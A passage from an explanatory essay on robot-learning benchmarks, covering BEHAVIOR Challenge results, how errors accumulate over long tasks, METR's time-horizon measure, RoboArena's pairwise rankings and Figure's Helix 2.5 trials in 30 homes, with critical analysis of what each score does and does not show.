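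For the 50 new chores, the team started each code from a weighted average of the codes for similar old chores. The code for freezing fruit, for example, began as a mixture of the codes for freezing pies, storing food and clearing food from the table into the fridge. The team then trained the policy on 200 demonstrations of freezing fruit. The mixture was a useful starting point, but a 101st chore would need a new code, and the team did not test whether such a code would work without further training. The policy's score therefore doesn't measure zero-shot performance on new tasks.

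Other leading systems do read instructions but also rely on being given the task number. He and colleagues noticed that 17 tasks begin in the same kitchen, where the robot's first view reveals little about which chore to do. They sorted the 100 tasks into 17 groups so that no two tasks in a group started in the same room, and trained a small add-on to the main policy for each group. At test time, the task number determines which add-on the robot uses. With everything else equal, the add-ons raised the success rate on the public set from 21.3% to 26.9%.

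The A²-MEAS project shows a larger effect. Its single policy for all 100 tasks succeeded in 27.2% of public-set attempts. Choosing a policy and settings separately for each task raised this to 40.6%, before any help from the coordinator. This is close to the "big switch statement" between specialists that Adams and colleagues warned about, although these specialists share most of their training. The 27.2% figure is the better measure of how much one policy can do.

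#### The bacon on the lower shelf

The skills a policy learns can be narrow. For example, Robot Learning Collective's policy had a Q-score of 0.757 for cooking bacon in 2025, but the 2026 version scored 0 even though it was better on most tasks.

In seven of the ten public test cases, the tray of bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in all 199 training demonstrations that the team checked. This change wouldn't stop a person who knew how to cook bacon. Larchenko and colleagues think the lower shelf probably contributed to the collapse, but it can't explain all of it, because the policy also scored zero in the other three cases. The policy had also changed between the two years, so isolating the effect of the shelf would require testing the same policy with only the tray moved.

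Other teams' results show that the lower shelf did not make the task impossible. A system that failed completely whenever the tray was low and did everything right in the other three cases would have had a Q-score of 0.30. A²-MEAS scored 0.61 on the public cases, and the runner-up's system averaged 0.45. Both systems must have met some of the conditions with the tray on the lower shelf, though they seldom finished the task.

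The failure resembles the ones that Zhou and colleagues produced on LIBERO by moving objects, except that this one was unintended. The tray happened to be at one height in the demonstrations, so training on them did not prepare a policy for other heights. A high score on a BEHAVIOR task is evidence that the policy can handle the kinds of variation in its training data, but much weaker evidence that it can handle other kinds.

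The demonstrations and the tests also take place in the same seven homes, so a policy can learn during training where the kitchen is. In the coffee test, the robot would have to find the kitchen itself. Moving the 100 tasks to a few homes that appear in no demonstration would make the benchmark a far better test of generality, and BEHAVIOR-1K already has 50 simulated settings to choose from.

#### What the tasks still require

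BEHAVIOR still tests more than memory. The robot has to cross rooms without falling over, use two arms, and keep working for several minutes. Objects' starting positions vary between test cases, so replaying a recording would not work. A robot may also have to plan how to use its hands. Larchenko and colleagues saw their robot skip a step, arrive at a closed fridge with both hands full, and get stuck.

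There is also evidence that policies learn skills that carry over between chores. When Qu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, the policies succeeded at only two of the tasks. Training one policy on seven, ten and then all 50 tasks steadily increased the number of tasks with at least one success. Demonstrations of other chores should not have helped if the policies were only memorising a separate motion for each one.

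The claim that the tasks require memory needs more qualification. They should, since a kitchen can look much the same before and after the robot has done part of a job. In the A²-MEAS project's tests on 12 tasks, a policy trained to use images from the previous few seconds succeeded 13.3% of the time with them and 8.3% without them. But many systems get help remembering over longer stretches, because their designers divide each task into stages and tell the policy which stage it has reached.

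He et al. compared two ways of estimating which stage of a task the robot had reached. One used a model that estimated progress from camera images, and the other used a clock that divided the time limit into equal parts, regardless of what the robot had done. On the public set, the success rate was 26.9% with the model and 25.2% with the clock. Since the clock did nearly as well, either the model is poor or the tasks follow such a regular schedule that remembering what has happened matters less than one would think. In either case, a good score is not strong evidence of memory.

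BEHAVIOR is strongest as a measure of movement and object handling. A policy that completes 40% of these chores has considerable physical skill, which LIBERO's short tabletop tasks could not have shown. The challenge doesn't test whether the policy could do the same chores in another house, or a different chore in the same house.

### The headline that robots fail 88% of chores

Many people know BEHAVIOR's results only through one statistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the state of AI, says that robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks". It contrasts this with 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does mostly short tasks such as opening a drawer. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* restates the figure as a failure rate and presents the contrast as one between the laboratory and the home.

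The 12% is the 2025 winner's score on the hidden set, 12.4%, and it was measured in a simulator. The contrast with RLBench is therefore between two simulations, one with short tasks at a fixed spot and one with long tasks spread over several rooms. It suggests that being good at single movements is not enough to finish a chore. But it cannot show how much harder the real world is than a simulation, although most readers would take it that way.

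Popular accounts introduced more errors. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives "folding clothing or washing dishes" as examples, but neither is among the 50 tasks that produced the number. The closest are washing a baseball cap and putting away clean dishes. eWeek's headline refers to a humanoid robot, but the simulated robot has a mobile base instead of legs.

"Fails 88% of tasks" also doesn't mean the same thing as "fails 88% of attempts." The runner-up in 2025 failed almost 89% of its attempts on the hidden set but completed 22 of the 50 tasks at least once. In 2026, A²-MEAS completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once, while failing more than half of its attempts on the public set. The difference matters in a home, where people might accept a robot that can do only 12% of chores but does those every time, whereas one that attempts every chore and fails seven times out of eight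 would be useless.

The failure rate of about 88% dates from late 2025 and is no longer the state of the art. By November 2026, the best success rate on the hidden set was 48.2%, which put the failure rate at about 52%, even though there were twice as many tasks and less time for each.

Robots may still not be ready for ordinary homes, as the headline suggested. Rivière and Denain, who assessed robots task by task for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots that navigate, such as those delivering food, are already in commercial use, but that for most household tasks, no company yet sells a robot. This is better evidence about homes than a simulator score, even one that rose from 12.4% to 48.2%.

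## Long tasks: how errors accumulate and how systems recover

In BEHAVIOR's simulated homes, robots storing food did most of the chore in nearly every attempt but seldom finished it. Because of results like these, researchers treat task length as a separate test of ability. Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between partial and full completion.

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which have to succeed, and the robot has the same probability p of succeeding at each one. If the outcome of one step doesn't affect the others, the robot completes the task with probability pⁿ.

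A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task in 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish 82%. Its chance of finishing falls to one half after 13 or 14 steps at the 95% rate, and after 69 steps at the 99% rate.

A robot can also notice a mistake and fix it. If r is the chance that it repairs a failed step before moving on, each step effectively succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r, which is 0.99 when p = 0.95 and r = 0.8. A robot that repairs four out of five failures therefore does as well as one that makes a fifth as many mistakes and repairs none. Repairing only half of its failures would still raise its success rate on the 20-step task from 36% to 60%.

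### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula assumes that steps don't affect each other and that every attempt is equally hard. Real tasks violate these assumptions, which can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Multiplying the average per-step success rate across a task underestimates overall success when failures cluster in the same attempts. If a robot never fails a step in half of all kitchens and gets each step right 90% of the time in the other half, its average is 95% per step. Multiplying that average over 20 steps predicts that it will finish the task 36% of the time. But it would finish every time in the easy kitchens and 12% of the time in the hard ones, or 56% overall.

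The formula is too optimistic when a step succeeds in a way that spoils a later one. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the report on A²-MEAS, gives the example of a robot that picks up a bottle with a grip unsuited to pouring. Both skills may work well in separate tests, but the robot may have had little practice at pouring from that grip. Even a large set of demonstrations covers few such combinations well. In 30 of BEHAVIOR's demonstrations of packing a toolbox, somebody puts a drill in the box. The two operations before that step form 16 different sequences, none of which appears in more than five demonstrations.

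Recovery has limits too. In one simulated attempt, the A²-MEAS policy dropped a boxing glove on the way to the washing machine, picked it up and finished the wash, although no demonstration of that chore included such a recovery. In another, it picked up a fallen ear of corn but spent so long on retries that it ran out of time. In a third, a lamp fell into a gap between two pieces of furniture and stayed there, the kind of failure for which r is close to zero.

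### The pour-over coffee experiment

A²-MEAS tested recovery on a real robot that makes pour-over coffee in about four minutes. The tests covered two steps where a failed grasp can interrupt the work: moving a filter from a rack to the rim of a cup, and moving it from the cup to a container.

The comparison began after the robot had missed its grasp and moved back. In one condition, the same policy simply tried again. In the other, the policy tried again with a small add-on, called an adapter, which changes its movements using the current camera images and a record of what has just happened. The policy itself was identical in both conditions. Each result comes from 100 trials:

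| Step | Policy retries alone | Policy retries with the adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the filter on the cup | 14% | 94% |
| Remove the filter from the cup | 8% | 82% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. They also show why retrying is a weak recovery strategy for a robot. A policy that sees almost the same scene is likely to make almost the same movement, so its attempts aren't independent. Some failed grasps may also have left the filter in an awkward position, making the next attempt harder.

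The 20-step robot from the earlier example would finish 42% of its attempts if it repaired 14% of its failures, and 94% if it repaired 94%. This assumes that the robot recovers equally well at every step, but the team measured recovery at two steps that it had trained the adapter to correct. The repair rates are for completing a step after a failure, not for making a whole cup of coffee. The team reports that the robot has made more than 100 cups, but this is a count of successes, not a success rate.

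The gains on whole tasks in simulation were much smaller. On 12 BEHAVIOR chores, a fuller version of the adapter raised the success rate from 41.7% to 52.5%, and from 50.8% to 58.3% on new test cases of the same chores. One reason is that the system could fix a mistake and still fail the task. In the attempts where it tried to correct something, it restored the necessary physical condition 55% of the time but completed the task only 44% of the time.

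### RoboCasa365: single skills and combined tasks

Researchers need to test skills both separately and together to find out how much difficulty comes from combining them. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark set in simulated kitchens, with 65 tasks that need a single skill, such as opening a drawer or turning a knob, and 300 that combine skills.

They trained four policies on 300 of the tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each, and tested them on 50. The test included 16 combined tasks from the training set and another 16 of similar difficulty that the policies had never trained on. These were the success rates:

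| Policy | Single skills | Combined tasks, seen in training | Combined tasks, not seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T N1.5 | 43.0% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| π0 | 36.3% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 15.7% | 0.2% | 1.25% |

The error-accumulation formula predicts a drop of roughly the size seen between the first column and the second. If GR00T N1.5 has a 43% chance of completing each skill, it should complete two in a row 18% of the time and three in a row 8% of the time. Its result of 9.6% lies between these. The results for π0 and π0.5 also fit a chain of just under three skills. The match is only rough, since the real tasks range from two to 15 subtasks, but it suggests that weak single skills could account for most of the drop.

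The tasks in the last column are about as hard as those in the column before, yet GR00T N1.5 did less than half as well on them, probably because they were unfamiliar and not because of their length. A benchmark with only long, unfamiliar tasks would not have separated the two effects.

All four policies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do much better. The tasks are also not very long, with most of the human demonstrations lasting 10 to 60 seconds.

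### LongAct: planning without the hands

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and removes the physical difficulty. Its benchmark, LongAct, has 300 household jobs in simulated homes with several rooms. The agent gives commands such as "pick", "open" or "slice", and the simulator carries them out, so a job can't fail because of a poor grip. The simulator also provides the distance to each object and identifies which parts of the image belong to it.

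The difficulty comes from the requests. In one, the agent must set up a study area by putting a laptop and a mug of pens on the bedroom desk, bringing a cup of coffee and turning on the lamp. It has to find all of these objects, decide on an order and remember what it has already done. A request has nine goals on average. People typically need more than 500 steps to complete one, and AI agents often need more than 2,000.

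The best system, GPT-5 with a harness called HoloMind, met 59% of the goal conditions, compared with 93% for people. It fully completed 16% of the jobs. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so these figures don't represent the best that AI can do in late 2026. But they show that a capable model can fail at long household jobs even when the jobs require no dexterity.

They also show that real tasks can depart far from the simple formula. If an agent had an independent 59% chance of meeting each of nine goals, it would complete fewer than 1% of the jobs. The actual completion rate is many times higher, so the successes must cluster in certain jobs, probably because some are shorter or easier than others. A mixture of easy and hard kitchens would have the same effect.

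The HoloMind harness raised the score of a small version of another model, Qwen3-VL, from 0.74% to 25%, and that of a large version from 6.1% to 51%. HoloMind breaks a job into goals, keeps a map of where things are, and has a separate component that looks for mistakes. A LongAct score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and much of it depends on how well the system keeps track of a job.

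### METR's time horizon

Software tasks have a better-known measure of length. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

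1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is logistic. If h is the model's time horizon and t is the time a human takes to do the task, the logarithm of the odds of success is β × log₂(h/t), where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the odds are even. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts β at roughly 0.6 for its software tasks. At that value, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model has a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its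 horizon.

The error-accumulation formula predicts a steeper fall. If a model has a 50% chance of getting through one stretch of work, it should have a 25% chance of getting through two. METR notes that the philosopher Toby Ord has made this argument, which leads to an exponential curve instead of a logistic one. The actual fall may be gentler partly because failures cluster on certain tasks here too. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every failure were bad luck, far more tasks would have mixed results.

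*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks. At this rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

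A model with a time horizon of 27 hours would fail half of all 27-hour jobs, so one can't safely rely on it for a given job of that length. With β at 0.6, it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about five and a half hours. The estimates are also imprecise. One of the method's developers, writing for METR (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range from under two hours to over 20.

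Critics object that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that they are scored automatically and that few penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports this. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a horizon of a few hours at most. The figure had been 23% in March, so growth is steep on this measure too. But the 27 hours apply to well-defined tasks with checkable answers and are not equivalent to more than three working days of ordinary research.

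### A time horizon for robots

No robot benchmark has an established equivalent, but there are some rough figures. The METR author mentions in passing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. For self-driving, METR used data on Tesla's cars and found a doubling time of about 20 months. The self-driving case is a useful precedent because a car's record can be expressed as the average time between failures, a measure that would also suit a robot that works all day.

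METR's formula would also give a crude time horizon of a little over five minutes for the 2026 BEHAVIOR winner, which completed just under half of its attempts at chores whose demonstrations last 5.9 minutes on average. Comparing this with 27 hours of software work would be misleading, because the BEHAVIOR times come from people steering a simulated robot, who would probably be faster using their own hands. The winning policy had also trained on 200 demonstrations of every chore.

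A more basic problem with human time is that a time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which isn't true of every kind of task. METR found that the length of a video has little effect on how well models answer questions about it, perhaps because an answer depends on a few moments however long the video is. Even in software, success rates vary with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

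For robots, the time a person needs is likely to be a worse guide to how hard a task is. A person can thread a needle in a few seconds and may need several minutes to carry boxes to the garage, but carrying the boxes is probably easier for a robot. We would expect this from Moravec's paradox, because people are quick at the movements that evolution has had the longest to refine.

*EBench* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labelled 26 simulated tasks by length, precision and other features. The best policy overall, π0.5, had a success rate of 36.9% on the long tasks and no more than about 43% on the short ones. Precision made a much bigger difference. The policy's success rate was 51.9% when it could be off by 10 centimetres or more, and at most 11.3% when it had to be accurate to within a centimetre. The long tasks lasted only about 33 seconds or more, so length might matter more in a ten-minute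 chore. But a time horizon that ignored precision would be a poor summary of what this policy can do.

Mistakes are also usually easier to undo in software than in household work. A programming agent can usually restore an earlier version of a file and run the test again, but a robot that breaks an egg can't repair it. Part of the difference between hours-long software tasks and minutes-long household tasks may therefore come from easier recovery rather than fewer mistakes per step.

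### Whether long tasks are the fairest test

The best argument for long tasks is that people want robots to do whole jobs, not just pick up one plate. Long tasks also make differences between robots easier to see. Two robots with success rates of 99% and 99.5% per step look almost identical in a short test, but over 100 steps the first finishes 37% of its attempts and the second 61%. On RoboTwin 2.0's short two-armed tasks, A²-MEAS and several competitors all score above 90%, which makes them hard to tell apart.

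The objection to long tasks is that their scores combine planning, dexterity and reliability in one number. A robot that always makes the right plan but has a 95.5% chance of carrying out each of 20 steps will finish 40% of its attempts. So will a robot that carries out every step perfectly but makes the wrong plan 60% of the time. The two robots would get the same score, but engineers would have to fix different things. Gao and colleagues found differences of this kind in a policy called InternVLA-A1, which succeeded at 35.9% of tasks that involved moving around but only 5.0% of those that required fine work from a fixed position.

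The objection is right that a long-task score doesn't show why a robot failed, but that doesn't make the score unfair. Somebody who wants to leave a robot alone with the dishes needs to know how often the dishes get done, and a combined score measures that. The score becomes misleading when people treat it as a measure of planning or intelligence. To support claims about either, a benchmark should also report success on single skills, as RoboCasa365 does, and results with the physical difficulty removed, as in LongAct. The rate of recovery after a failure would also be useful, because two robots that make the same number of mistakes can differ greatly in how many they repair.

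Long tasks are also a poor substitute for varied ones. The coffee robot's four-minute sequence of dependent steps is longer than most of RoboCasa365's tasks, but the unfamiliar combinations in RoboCasa365 are better evidence of whether a robot could do a job it hadn't been trained to do.

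## Tests on real robots: RoboArena and Figure's trials in 30 homes

Most of the robot scores covered so far come from simulators, which can test every policy in identical scenes. Testing on a real robot removes any doubt about the physics, but nobody can set up a real scene exactly the same way twice, especially in two different cities. Researchers have usually chosen a few fixed tasks and copied the lighting, camera angles and object positions as closely as they can. Such a test covers too few scenes to measure a policy meant to work anywhere.

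In RoboArena, researchers at different universities choose their own tasks and compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which. Figure, a Californian robot maker, instead sent its humanoid into 30 rented homes to do three chores and counted how often it finished them.

### How a RoboArena comparison works

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, set out the procedure:

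1. A central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator receives only their network addresses.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as "put the marker in the bowl".
3. The robot attempts the task with one policy. The evaluator then puts everything back as closely as possible, and the robot tries again with the other policy.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the one they preferred and explains the choice in a few words.

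Only the two attempts within a comparison have to start from the same scene. The next comparison can involve a different task in another country, so the variety of tasks grows with the number of evaluators.

All the evaluators use the same type of robot, a seven-jointed arm with a simple gripper, mounted on a wheeled table. The policies stay on their owners' computers and control the arm over the internet, so a company can enter without handing over its model. Before a new policy joins the pool, a specially trained evaluator tries it out, ready to stop the arm if it does something dangerous.

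### From preferences to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model is the standard way to turn such votes into a ranking. It gives each policy a number for its ability. If two policies have abilities a and b, the first wins a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)). Equal abilities give each policy a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.1 gives the better policy a 75% chance. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, as do many rankings of chatbots and image generators by public vote.

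Suppose that evaluators compare three policies, A, B and C, 20 times per pair:

| Pair | Votes | Winner's chance in the fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A wins 15, B wins 5 | 66% |
| B and C | B wins 15, C wins 5 | 66% |
| A and C | A wins 14, C wins 6 | 79% |

In this model, odds multiply. If A beats B at three to one and B beats C at three to one, A should beat C at nine to one, or 90% of the time. But A won only 70% of its comparisons with C, so no three abilities fit all the votes exactly. The fitting procedure picks the abilities that make the full set of 60 votes most likely, which are about 0.66 for A, 0 for B and −0.66 for C. With these values, each policy's expected number of wins matches its real total of 29 for A, 20 for B and 11 for C.

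The predictions depend only on the differences between abilities, so adding 5 to all three numbers would change none of them. The ranking therefore cannot show whether A is any good. A policy can rank first while failing most of its tasks, which is one reason evaluators also record progress scores.

The model also assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, and in RoboArena they plainly don't. If many of the comparisons between A and C involved very easy tasks, A would have had little chance to show its advantage. Atreya and colleagues therefore developed a version that sorts comparisons into hidden types of task. For a policy of ability a on a type of difficulty d, it calculates

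s = 1 / (1 + exp(d − a − f)),

where f is an adjustment for how well that policy suits that type. The number s works like a chance of success. Policy A's chance of winning on the type is its own s multiplied by (1 − s) for policy B, in other words the chance that A succeeds and B fails. The model then averages over the types according to how common they are.

On a very easy type, with s at 0.98 for A and 0.95 for B, A wins 4.9% of the time and B 1.9%. In nearly all the other cases both succeed, so it is hard to tell from the comparison which is better. The method estimates the abilities, difficulties and adjustments from the votes alone, but the researchers have to choose the number of types.

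### How well the votes match a fuller test

In the original experiment, evaluators at seven institutions made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. After each comparison, the evaluator ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress across all attempts and used that ranking as the reference.

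They then checked how closely less laborious methods could reproduce the reference ranking. One was a conventional laboratory test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. The rankings from pairwise votes correlated better with the reference than the conventional test did, and the version with task types came closest. In random subsets of the votes, about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and more votes improved it further.

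This comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the votes and the reference come from the same tasks, scenes and evaluators, whereas the conventional test had to predict results on tasks it didn't include. The experiment is good evidence that running two policies per task can replace running all seven. To find out whether the ranking would hold for new evaluators and tasks, the team would have to leave some institutions out of the votes and predict the results at those institutions.

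Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. People who live with a robot may care about that too. But the votes partly reflect what evaluators like to watch, and Atreya and colleagues recommend publishing one ranking based on progress scores and another based on votes.

### The leaderboard and its thin samples

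Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 evaluation sessions up to 17 July 2026, about six times as many as in the original RoboArena experiment. The number of policies has also grown, so the newest ones may have been in very few comparisons.

Around mid-2026, world action models such as DreamZero were near the top of the leaderboard. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes Spirit, a vision-language-action model from a Chinese start-up, as a contender for first place but warns that its sample is small. A policy that wins seven of its first ten comparisons could have a true win rate from about 40% to 89%.

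In the original paper's scheme, an evaluator earns one credit for each comparison and can use it to have others test the evaluator's own policy. This is a sensible way to share the work, but it also lets people help judge a contest in which their own policies compete. The essay's discussion of benchmark hacking includes the evaluators who left comparisons unfinished.

Unfinished comparisons bias the results most when they aren't missing at random. If a policy would win 20 of 40 comparisons, but an evaluator recognises it by its movements and abandons half of the ones it is losing, its record becomes 20 wins out of 30, or 67%. A warning about small samples wouldn't reveal this problem, because 30 comparisons is a respectable number. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the system against evaluators who try to distort the results.

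### Whether simulators rank policies the same way

Researchers can also use real-robot rankings to check simulators. NVIDIA runs RoboLab, a simulated benchmark in which most tasks require an arm to pick things up and put them elsewhere. The company reports that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's.

Some of the scores behind this claim are far apart and others are almost equal. In one group of RoboLab's simulated tasks, the policy π0-FAST succeeded in 98 of 420 attempts, or 23.3%. The related policy π0 succeeded in 27, and PaliGemma-binning, which encodes movements more crudely, in 24. π0-FAST, the clear leader in simulation, was also the strongest policy in RoboArena's original experiment on real robots, where the crude encoding also did worse than more expressive ones.

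It's unclear whether they agree on the other two, because three successes in 420 attempts could easily be luck. In another group of 840 simulated attempts, the order reversed, with 23 successes for PaliGemma-binning and 16 for π0.

A strong overall correlation can therefore hide disagreement about policies of similar quality. If a list runs from very weak to very good policies, two tests will correlate well just by separating the weak from the good. Somebody choosing a policy usually wants to know which of the top three is best, and the evidence on that is thinner. When the leaderboards essay made its comparison, RoboLab ranked NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy first and π0.5 second, although DreamZero was second on the complex tasks. Spirit, which was competing for the lead in RoboArena, wasn't in RoboLab.

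The essay's author helped run an earlier contest, HomeRobot, in which robots had to find an object in a home and move it somewhere else. About 60 teams entered the simulated part, and the organisers briefly tried three of the systems in a real apartment. The same system won both parts. This is encouraging, but if the three finalists were equally good, it would happen by chance a third of the time.

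The essay also reports that PolaRiS, another simulated test, correlates well with real performance, but its makers chose the entrants and don't update the list. A good simulator can probably tell strong policies from weak ones on short tasks with objects. But its success rates may be far from the real ones, even if it ranks the policies correctly.

### Three chores in 30 homes

Figure's trials give a real success rate directly. On 17 September 2026, the company published *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, a report on Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoid robot. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of video from them.

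According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), Figure fixed the marking rules before the trials began. The robot had to do one of these jobs in each attempt:

- **Tidy a living room:** put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- **Fold towels:** fold each towel so that its four corners meet to within an inch, and put it in a basket, within three minutes per towel. A full success required four towels.
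- **Make a bed:** bring both pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet, with a minute for each pillow and each side.

There was no partial credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. Staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels and messed up the bedding without returning anything to a set position. People still took some part in the tasks. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which a person hands the robot the basket.

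"Zero-shot" here refers to the homes and the objects. Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes and had kept the toys, towels and bedding out of the training data for the chores. An AI model checked for overlaps, and people reviewed its findings. But Figure had trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere, with a separate policy for each. The robot met the coffee test's requirement of an unfamiliar house, though only for chores it had been trained to do.

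Even so, a home robot that can work in each house without preparation is a real advance. Another approach is to train the robot on site. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that two SeeLight S1 robots learned their chores in a model apartment in Wuhan in less than a month. Customers might reasonably object to waiting that long, or to repeating the training after they move.

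### What the 56% means

Figure compared two sets of policies, with 420 attempts each. Both learned the chores from the same data, but one set had first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | With Index | Without Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
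| Make a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Fold four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidy the toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last figure as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

If the 420 attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be just under five percentage points either way, compared with about ten for only 90 attempts. But attempts in the same home share a bed, a floor and a table, so they probably aren't independent. With an average of 14 attempts per home, a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 between results within each home would widen the margin to about seven points. If every attempt in a home had the same result, the 420 attempts would give only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the margin would be 18 points. Even then, the difference between the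 two columns would be far too large to be luck.

According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Figure's leaders also stressed that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a robot that succeeded in only 30% of attempts, with 14 attempts in each of 30 homes, would still have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in every home. Success rates for each home would be much more useful, because they would show whether a few difficult homes caused most of the failures.

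As in other long tasks, scoring only whole chores magnifies the difference between the policies. If each of 14 toys had the same independent chance of ending up in the basket, a 40% success rate on the whole chore would mean about a 94% chance per toy, and a 5% success rate would mean about 81%.

#### A weak opponent

The policies without Index started from random numbers and saw only the data for their chore. Everything else was the same, so the comparison is a fair way to isolate the effect of Index. But few developers would now build a household robot that way. Even Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model that had already trained on images and text. The 48-point gap therefore doesn't show that Index is better than the usual starting point, or how Helix 2.5 compares with any other company's robot.

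Removing one kind of data from a complete system is often more informative. When Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 without recordings from other robots in many different environments, the model's success rate on tests similar to its training fell from 83% to 57%. This suggests that those recordings matter even when the rest of the training is strong.

Figure adds that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of the Index data, but a small share of a huge dataset can still be a lot of training data. 爱范儿 reports that at one point 30 minutes of new video arrived every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, 1.9% of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours, before Figure discards unsuitable material. In comparison, all 10,000 demonstrations for the first BEHAVIOR Challenge total a little over 1,200 hours.

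Figure also trained models on four amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest, and found that errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily as the data increased. Figure could forecast the error of the largest run from the smaller ones. This is a good reason to expect gains from more data, but the experiment measured movement predictions rather than finished chores, so it doesn't show how much data it would take to get from 56% to 90%.

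#### Unfamiliar homes or unreliable hands

Two rivals responded to the results within days. In 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, points to the 183 failures and argues that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, who develops humanoid systems at another company, argues that the results prove that systems trained by imitation can't generalise, because a system that generalises should work every time in a new place.

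Zhao's point is sound, because few people would accept a robot that fails to finish a chore almost 40% of the time. His company reports that its ACT-2 system folded clothes in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. Each of those attempts involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels, but that explains only part of the difference, since a 62% chance of finishing four towels corresponds to about 89% for each towel. The remaining gap could come from the robot, the fabric, the setting or the need to put each towel in a basket.

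Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow from the data. A robot can fail in an unfamiliar home because the home is new to it or because it is unreliable in any home. To separate these causes, Figure would have to run the same policies in a home where they had trained. If they succeeded 95% of the time there, the drop to 56% in unfamiliar homes would be a failure to generalise, but if they succeeded only 56% of the time in both, they would have generalised perfectly and would be unreliable everywhere.

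Figure's comparison with Helix 02 comes closest to this test. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 matched the older model's success rate on the same task, although Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it and used twice as much data for the task. This suggests that unfamiliar homes weren't the main problem, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### When the maker is also the examiner

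Figure took several precautions that many robot demonstrations lack. It used one fixed version of each policy in all 30 homes, didn't use test results to choose that version, and published the failures. Figure says the evaluations were also blind, but blinding probably helped less than it does in RoboArena, because one robot nearly always failed and anyone who watched a few attempts could guess which one it was.

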